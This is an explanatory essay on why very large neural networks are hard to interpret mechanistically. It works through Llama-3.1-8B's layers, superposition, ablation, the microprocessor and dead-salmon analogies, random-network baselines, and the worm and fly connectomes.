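# Practical limits on interpreting the structure of very large neural networks

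## What a large network contains and what reading it would require

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Almost all of it consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which an automatic training process sets. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from those numbers how a model arrives at its outputs. Unlike scientists studying a brain, anyone who holds a model's weights can read every one of them, copy them, change a few and run the model again. But it is still hard to say which weights produce a given behaviour. Much of the difficulty is practical. A model has a great many parts, it is unclear what should count as a part, and a convincing explanation can be wrong.

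### One token through one layer

Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient model to examine because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and because its design is typical. *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) found that Google's Gemma models follow mostly the same layout as the Llama family. The dimensions below come from Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

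The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English, a Llama 3 token covers just under four characters on average. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model looks up a list of 4,096 numbers in a table for each token. This list starts the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running vector that every later stage reads from and adds to. Its numbers are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input, whereas the weights stay the same. The model makes its prediction at the last position, "is".

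Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each has two stages. The first, attention, moves information between positions using 32 heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at "is" by a matrix of weights to get a shorter vector, the query. Two more matrices turn the vectors at "is" and at every earlier position into keys and values. The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and a standard function converts these scores into shares that sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. If the key at "France" scores much higher than the others, the head moves mostly information from "France" to "is". A fourth matrix combines the outputs of all 32 heads into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.

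The second stage is the MLP block, which processes each position separately and holds most of the weights. For a Llama-style model, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives its formula as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x].$$

Here x is the stream vector after rescaling to a standard size, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. The formula is easier to follow one hidden unit, or neuron, at a time. Neuron i has a gate vector g, an up vector u and a down vector d, each 4,096 numbers long. Its activation is

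$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

and it adds a_i times d_i to the stream. Suppose g·x comes to 2 and u·x to 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3, and the neuron pushes the stream a good way along d. If g·x had been −4, the activation would have been about −0.2 and the neuron would have done next to nothing. A negative u·x with an open gate makes the neuron push the other way, against d, so one neuron can have two quite different effects.

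Each layer has 14,336 of these neurons. The block sums their contributions and adds the total to the stream, which the next layer takes as its input. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with a stored vector for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and converts the comparisons into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

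### Why access to the weights is not understanding

The account above is complete enough to run the model by hand. For one token, this takes about 7.5 billion multiplications by weights, which would take a person about 238 years at one per second, nonstop. The person would get the answer "Paris" but would understand no better why the model produced it.

Ordinary software is easier to read than a neural network because people wrote each line for a purpose and gave the functions names. Training a network starts with random weights. It runs the model on text, measures how much probability the model gave to the actual next token, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have raised that probability. This repeats over trillions of tokens, and no step records why a weight moved or what job it ended up doing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic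 Interpretability* that developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

A reader also can't just look for the method a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People add and carry, but the model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers recognised it only in retrospect. That model was tiny, and its task had an exact mathematical definition. A language model's task of continuing text sensibly has no such definition, so researchers have no specification to compare with what the weights do.

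### The arithmetic of scale

The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons in total. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 12,288 weights, so the MLP blocks contain about 5.6 billion weights, about 70 per cent of the model. Attention accounts for about 1.3 billion of the rest, and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back account for about 1.1 billion.

A reader who spent one minute on each neuron, enough to glance at the passages that activate it most and write a label, would need about 7,600 hours for the whole model, or nearly four years of full-time work. That is a big job but a feasible one, and a team or labeling software could shorten it a great deal.

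Neurons write into a shared stream, so one neuron's effect on the output can depend on what the others have written. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10^11 pairs of neurons. Examining each pair for one minute would take close to 880,000 working years, and there are about 150,000 times as many triples as pairs. The neurons in most pairs presumably interact little, but nobody knows in advance which pairs matter.

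All this concerns a small model. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral released the weights in late October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, by training K3 further. It also replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with sparse ones, which need less computation on long texts (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). In October, 刘 (2026) described K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world by parameter count in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*.

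Both Mistral Large 4 and K3 have far more parameters than they use on any one token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer replaces the single MLP block with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, 92 of the model's 93 layers are of this type. Each has 896 experts, from which the router picks 16, and two more that every token passes through. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running the model faster, gives the stream's width as 7,168 numbers, which a shared matrix compresses to 3,584 before the selected experts receive them. Each expert has 3,072 neurons. The 92 expert layers therefore contain about 254 million neurons, of which about 5 million take part in processing any one token.

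| Model | Layers counted | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Working years at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 4 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2.3 million | 19 |
| Llama 3, 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6.7 million | 56 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 2,758,656 | 254 million | 2,100 |

A working year here is 2,000 hours, and the figure for K3 leaves out its one ordinary layer.

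K3 differs from smaller networks in structure as well as size. Each of its layers can select 16 experts in about 7 × 10^33 ways, so two tokens with similar meanings may pass through different sets of neurons. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a plain running sum, the residual stream. K3 instead uses what its makers call attention residuals. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes these as connections across layers, each weighted by an attention score. A method that assumes the plain sum needs adapting before anyone can use it on K3.

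### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. One feature could be whether the text is in French. If the residual stream vectors at French tokens consistently have a larger component along some direction v than those at other tokens, then the dot product of v with a stream vector measures how strongly the model represents the text as French.

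Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers found many neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Networks would be simpler to interpret if each neuron represented one feature, as early work on image networks hoped. That work borrowed from neuroscience the doctrine that the single neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. If a neuron were active on both French text and chess notation, a label that mentioned only the French would be true but misleading.

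Superposition is one proposed cause. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \quad f_2 = (-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad f_3 = (-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}).$$

To store the features with strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃, the network adds up the three directions in those proportions. To recover the first one, it takes the dot product of the result with f₁. Since any two of the directions have a dot product of −½, the answer is

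$$s_1 - \tfrac12 s_2 - \tfrac12 s_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a network that sets negative readings to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, their readings are each ½ instead of 1. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the stored vector is zero. The scheme therefore works when features seldom occur together, which is plausible for features such as French text and chess notation.

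Using more directions than there are dimensions works far better when there are many dimensions. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in magnitude, so a network could use many more than 4,096 directions with only a little interference for each.

The two coordinates in the example behave like polysemantic neurons. The first takes the value 1 for feature one and −½ for either of the others. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the axes, each coordinate responds to both, even though the features do not interfere and there are no more features than coordinates. The reader is only using the wrong axes. Researchers still dispute how far the neurons of large models are in superposition. The answer determines whether they can read neurons directly or must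 first extract features with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. One circuit found in many language models completes repeated sequences using two attention heads, neither of which could make the prediction alone. For example, if a text has mentioned "Amina Okafor" and now reaches "Amina" again, the circuit predicts "Okafor". At the first "Okafor", a head in an early layer has already written into the stream that the preceding token was "Amina". At the second "Amina", a head in a later layer gives most of its attention to the position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies "Okafor" from there.

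Ablation means switching off or replacing a component to see how the output changes. If setting the early head's output to zero stops the model from completing repeated names, that is evidence for the account just given. The test is seldom conclusive. Another component may take over the head's function and hide the effect, or the zero may be so unlike the head's normal output that it disrupts later layers for reasons unrelated to names. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average output instead of zero.

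Superposition makes ablation harder to interpret. In the two-dimensional example, zeroing the first coordinate removes feature one completely and reduces the reading for each of the other two features by a quarter. A researcher who checked only feature one would report having found its location and miss the damage to the other two.

### Describing, predicting and ruling out

"Understanding" a network can mean several things, and much disagreement comes from confusing these meanings. A bank, for example, might want a language model to answer customers' letters.

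The easiest goal is to describe one part of the network. For example, an engineer might find that a neuron is active on French text. This description can be correct and useful without showing what the model will write, because the neuron may have little influence on the output or share its influence with thousands of others.

Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires knowing more than the label alone. For example, an engineer might use knowledge of the mechanism to predict, before running the model, whether it will answer a French letter in French if the customer's address is in Geneva and the account is in English. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding in their review as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it.

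Suppose a bank's lawyers require that a model never disclose one customer's balance to another. This requirement covers every possible input, so testing alone cannot establish that the model meets it. There are about 10^102 different prompts of only twenty tokens. If a million trials produce no failures, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million, provided the trials resemble real requests. At a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 disclosures daily. A rare phrase that triggers the behaviour could be missing from every trial. Understanding the model's mechanism might rule out disclosure, but only if that understanding covers every part that could contribute, because any unexplained part might produce the behaviour. An account of 90 per cent of the model may therefore be of little use to the lawyers, even though a description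 of a single neuron can be useful by itself.

### Five practical limits

The number of parts is the most obvious obstacle and perhaps the most tractable. Software can label individual parts in bulk, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The work of studying how parts act together grows much faster. For example, K3 has about 550 times as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B and about 300,000 times as many pairs of neurons.

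Interpreting a network also requires choosing a unit of analysis. In Sharkey and colleagues' account, reverse engineering means decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what they do, and then testing the descriptions, so a bad decomposition undermines the later steps. Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, and whole layers seem too coarse. Even the word "neuron" is used inconsistently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B as having 33 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or about 135,000 in total. Those figures match the width of the residual stream, apparently counted once at the input and once after each layer. Counting MLP units instead gives 458,752. Anyone comparing two results on the same model needs to check first that they concern the same units.

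Coverage is the share of a network's behaviour or computation that an explanation accounts for. Researchers measure this share against different totals, so a percentage of neurons labelled can't be converted into a percentage of predictions reproduced. An explanation might label most of the neurons but account for little of the behaviour if the labels are vague, or it might account for one behaviour almost completely with a few dozen neurons out of half a million.

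Explanations of a trained network are hard to check because there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers want to establish an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the computation the network performs. A label based on the twenty passages that activate a neuron most will naturally fit those passages, but it may not fit the thousands that activate the neuron moderately, which together may matter more to the output. Better tests use the label to predict activations on new text, or change the component and check whether the output shifts as the explanation implies. Each of these tests takes more work than writing the label.

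The remaining limit is access, because the weights of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's leading GPT models are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat most of what the two companies report about the insides of those models. Open weights solve only part of the problem. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records that Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro has been on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since early November 2026. But 问舟 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit precision and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, far more than a single machine with consumer graphics cards can run. Interpretability work also has to store the model's activations. K3 uses about 5 million neurons per token, so storing their activations at two bytes each takes about 10 megabytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels.

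## A microprocessor analysed as if it were a brain

Researchers can test their methods on a system that people already understand and see how much the methods recover, even though they have no known correct explanation of a large network to compare with. Lazebnik (2002) applied this idea to biology in a thought experiment, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* He was following a school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution.

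In the essay, biologists who know only that a radio is a box that plays music try to repair a broken one. They buy many working radios, sort the hundred or so parts inside by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time. A researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. It leads to a long metal object, which the field names the Most Important Component, until a student shows that some radios play without it and need a graphite object instead. Eventually the biologists have a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. The list would help them replace a part that had visibly burnt out. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, which doesn't change their appearance or connections. Lazebnik doubted that the biologists could fix that kind of fault.

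A trained repairman could fix the radio. Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits in a standard notation that gives the key quantities for each part, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, so they can calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik answered the objection that cells are too complex for this by arguing that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

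### Three video games on a simulated chip

Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) actually ran the experiment, using a computer chip instead of a radio and methods from neuroscience instead of cell biology. Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes the problem behind it as circular, because neuroscientists could not test their analysis methods without better data, and could not tell whether that data would be useful without tested methods.

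The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect. Their reconstruction could run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three "behaviours" and recorded the state of every transistor, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so the recordings cover only the games starting up.

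Engineers have a good explanation of how this chip works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, the arithmetic unit takes them from one-byte stores called registers and sends back the sum. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead towards this explanation.

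### What the methods found

They first analysed the wiring with an algorithm they had developed for brain tissue. It groups cells into types by what they connect to and at what distance. In the region around three of the registers, it found one group of transistors that hold a value between clock ticks, two groups that mostly invert signals, and another that controls transfers between the registers and a shared data line. These groups reflect real differences in function, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nothing in the grouping suggests that the chip follows instructions.

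Next they disabled every transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain area. In practice they forced the transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped exactly one. (The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

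Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of the curves resembled those of cells in the visual system. Yet none of the five transistors they present has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the screen and the computations both change between stages of the game. Similarly, a language-model neuron might be labelled as representing legal text because it is active on such text, even if it has no direct role in processing it.

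The transistors were also more coordinated than their pairwise correlations suggested. Among 64 transistors in Space Invaders, most pairs had little or no correlation. Yet shuffling the records drastically changed how often many of them switched at once, which would not happen if the transistors acted independently. A group can therefore be tightly coordinated even when most pairs in it look almost unrelated, so examining neurons two at a time may not be enough to understand a large network.

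Averaging the activity over small regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, though on the chip they are by-products of the computation. The regional averages were then analysed with Granger causality, which counts one signal as influencing another if adding the first signal's past to the second's own past improves predictions of the second. The analysis correctly found that the decoders affect the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall.

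The last method, dimensionality reduction, used all 3,510 transistors together. It describes each transistor's activity as a mixture of a few shared time courses. If X is the table of activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, the method looks for two much smaller tables W and H, with no negative entries, that minimise

$$\lVert WH - X\rVert^2.$$

H contains the shared time courses, and W contains the amount of each one in every transistor. Jonas and Kording used six time courses, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 known signals. One time course followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was the most successful of the analyses, but a list of signals in the chip doesn't explain how it adds two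 numbers. The comparison also depended on knowing the purpose of the 25 signals beforehand.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording point out that the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, which any program can use. It would therefore be misleading to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because its loss stops only that game.

An adder works through two numbers column by column and carries a 1 when a column overflows. Suppose a damaged transistor spoils the carry in one column, and only for one combination of digits. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds numbers with that combination before drawing its first frame, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor's function is still to carry a 1. A fourth game that did the same addition would also fail, and the transistor would no longer seem specific to Donkey Kong.

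So membership of the group of 186 depends on which games the researchers chose, the type of damage and the test. Forcing a transistor on does nothing if it would have been on anyway, and a fault that ruined the score ten minutes into the game would count as harmless. Ablation in a language model can mislead in the same way. If switching off a component stops the model from doing arithmetic but not from translating or writing verse, the component may do something general that, among the tasks tested, only arithmetic required.

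### What the failure implies

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real structure but fell well short of a satisfying understanding, even with complete data and freedom to run any experiment. They judged the results against the textbook account and gave no figure for the share of the chip explained. They needed a wiring diagram to simulate the chip, and did not conclude that such diagrams are useless. They wrote that neuroscientists trying to understand a processor "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", but did not claim that neuroscientists are incapable of understanding one.

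Many neuroscientists were unconvinced. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience called it an attack on a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. In the same article, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, whereas evolution shaped the brain. A chip can run any program, but in the brain "the software is the hardware". Brains also have many circuits that can take over when others fail.

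Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but deny that the differences excuse the methods. The chip is smaller than a brain, has one type of part and behaves identically every time, so most of the differences should have made the analysis easier. I find this reply convincing for scale and noise but less so for software, and the software difference matters for neural networks.

The code for Donkey Kong sits in a game cartridge, outside the 3,510 transistors, so no analysis of the transistors alone could have found it. A language model's weights, by contrast, contain both what it has learned and the means of using it. A component that only one behaviour needs might therefore be specialised for that behaviour, although ablation alone can't establish this. Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making an important part look unimportant when it is removed.

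Other critics thought better experiments were available. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that neuroscientists can stimulate small groups of cells directly, which Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with an adder. Benster concedes that this plan is weaker for brains, because nobody knows what the modules above the single neuron are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Researchers have the same difficulty choosing a unit of analysis for a language model.

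Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for one. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* gives some support to this suggestion. It describes an analysis of a fruit-fly circuit with fewer than a hundred neurons and one known job, tracking which way the head points. The author derived the circuit's effective structure, but then had to use optimisation to find connection strengths that made it work.

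Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University objected in Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not show that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools, would fail too. But he agreed that more data would not be enough without theory. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, argues that what was missing was a set of descriptions at several levels of detail, with a way to translate between them. Engineers use such descriptions to understand computers with trillions of parts. Coward argues that limited resources and the need to learn without disrupting old skills push brains towards modules too, so similar descriptions of brains should be possible.

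### A brain scan of a dead salmon

The chip experiment tests whether a method can find an answer known to exist. Researchers can also test a method where there is nothing to find, to see whether it still produces a positive result. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling.

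The scanner divides its image into small blocks called voxels, and the software tests whether the signal in each one changes between the photographs and periods of rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, which an inactive voxel should pass one time in a thousand, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant. Several formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

With 8,064 tests, about eight voxels should pass by luck. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

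$$1 - 0.999^{8064} \approx 0.9997.$$

Neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives tend to appear in clusters that look like active regions. Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive across all the tests, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. No active voxels remained with either correction, even at relaxed thresholds.

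All the main software packages included the corrections, but many researchers did not use them. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, the journal version of the study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, reports that 193 of 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so.

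Language models would produce more false positives. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so testing each one for a response to sarcasm at the salmon study's threshold of p < 0.001 would flag about 459 by chance, even if none responded to it.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A neural network with random weights is a good equivalent of the dead salmon for testing interpretability methods. It has the architecture of a real model but has learned nothing, so if a method finds a mechanism for a learned skill in it, that finding is spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) collected cases of this kind. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classifier's decision, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained language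 models. Searches for circuits in toy networks, including random ones, have found many incompatible explanations.

Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead-salmon experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google. They randomised its weights, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some when they did not correct for multiple tests. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations, also predicted this better than guessing.

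The probe succeeds because "awful" and "wonderful" enter the network as different vectors and usually remain different after passing through its random layers, so the probe can learn to tell them apart. Correcting for multiple tests does not help, because the effect is large and repeatable. The mistake is to compare the probe's results with guessing. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself instead.

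The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised copies, and gives each result a score T, such as the probe's accuracy. The p-value is then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with } T \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 copies score at least as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

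Méloux and colleagues tried this with 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so the result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only at the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the vectors for individual words before the first layer.

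They also repeated an experiment on whether a language model represents geography, using Pythia-160m, a small open model. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. Training those layers had therefore added some geographical structure, but much less than comparing the trained model with guessing would suggest.

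The test requires no retraining, and versions that use less compute randomise a single block or shuffle the labels. Some researchers would rather fix the individual methods than add statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many existing fixes, including random baselines for probes, are statistical remedies introduced case by case.

They also call the comparison with random networks a low bar, and the 6502 would clear it easily. A 6502 with its wires connected at random would presumably run none of the three games, so it would have no transistors whose removal stops just one of them, while the real chip has 186. The comparison can rule out effects that appear without training, but it can't distinguish a transistor specific to Donkey Kong from one that is part of an adder, or choose between explanations that fit the network equally well.

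## The complete wiring diagrams of a worm and a fly

Jonas and Kording could simulate the 6502 because they had its complete wiring diagram. Biologists now have a similar diagram, called a connectome, for a few small animals. It maps every neuron in the nervous system and every synapse, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, argue that nobody could make real progress in reverse-engineering a microprocessor without its wiring diagram. They consider connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a brain.

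### What the worm's map leaves out

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. The first map of them appeared in 1986, after researchers had spent a decade tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron-microscope images. The map had a large gap among the neurons of the nerve cord. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), some researchers who later attempted a whole diagram assumed, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. The neurons are the same from worm to worm, so each has a name and researchers can pool results from different animals.

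Even a complete map omits much, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. The number of synapses between two neurons only roughly indicates how strongly one affects the other, and the wiring doesn't always show whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. For example, the neuron AFD is equipped to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also signals with peptides (short chains of amino acids). The map also doesn't show how fast a signal travels, how connections change with experience, or which signals bypass the synapses.

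Randi and colleagues therefore measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. In each of 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others for up to 40 minutes. The recordings cover 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a reliable response in 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent. The experiment detected no signal between many pairs that are directly connected in the wiring diagram.

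A direct connection is not a fair prediction by itself, since signals also take indirect routes. So Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using synapse counts from the map, signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. They compared the simulated response x of each pair with the measured response y by fitting a line y = mx and calculating

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - mx)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

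where ȳ is the average measured response. A perfect match gives 1, and guessing the average for every pair gives 0. The wiring-based simulation scored below 0. It did contain some information, because the pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but it was a poor guide to the size of any particular response.

Missing connection strengths and signs explain only part of the mismatch. When Randi and colleagues fitted these values to their measurements, without adding connections to the map, the match improved but remained poor. They then repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing peptides and some other transmitters outside the synapses. These worms matched the wiring diagram somewhat better than normal ones.

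The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak connections. Stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. Another 53 pairs of neurons seem to communicate only by this route, and the true number is probably higher.

The simulation's assumptions about timing could explain some of the mismatch, and the engineered worms crawled at a fifth of normal speed or less. But the evidence from RID doesn't depend on the details of a simulation. Randi and colleagues also found that their measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

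### A whole fly brain with one free number

The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger. A consortium's 2024 map of an adult female's brain has 139,255 neurons (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, has 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of correction (新智元, 2026, *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞*). Both projects needed roughly half an hour of correction per neuron to establish its shape and contacts.

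Given how badly the wiring predicted signals in the worm, a simulation of the fly might seem hopeless. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried a very simple one anyway. They treated all 127,400 neurons in their version of the map as identical apart from their connections. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which follow

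$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g.$$

The voltage v moves towards a level set by the input g, which fades within a few milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two neurons if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v climbs from its resting value of −52 millivolts to −45, the neuron fires and resets. With the voltage's time constant T at 20 milliseconds and the input's time constant τ at 5, one spike arriving through n synapses raises the voltage by at most about 0.043n millivolts. A single spike therefore needs about 160 synapses to make another neuron fire on its own, and weaker connections help trigger a spike only when several signals arrive close together. Shiu and colleagues took every value from earlier work except the 0.275 millivolts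 per synapse, which was their only free parameter.

The researchers then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend the tube. All ten responded in the simulation, and eight could activate MN9.

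Shiu and colleagues also stimulated 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, to see which moved the feeding tube. The model had predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, although always predicting no movement would have been right about 87 per cent. Of all 164 predictions that they could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding these 106.

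Two of the successes were less predictable. In the simulation, one group of taste neurons that researchers had linked with attraction to weak salt suppressed feeding movements, and experiments confirmed this effect. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. Only the group with 103 synapses activated the cell strongly, both in the model and in real flies, although a reader with a list of direct connections would have expected both groups to do so. In the model, the other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody had tested that explanation in a fly.

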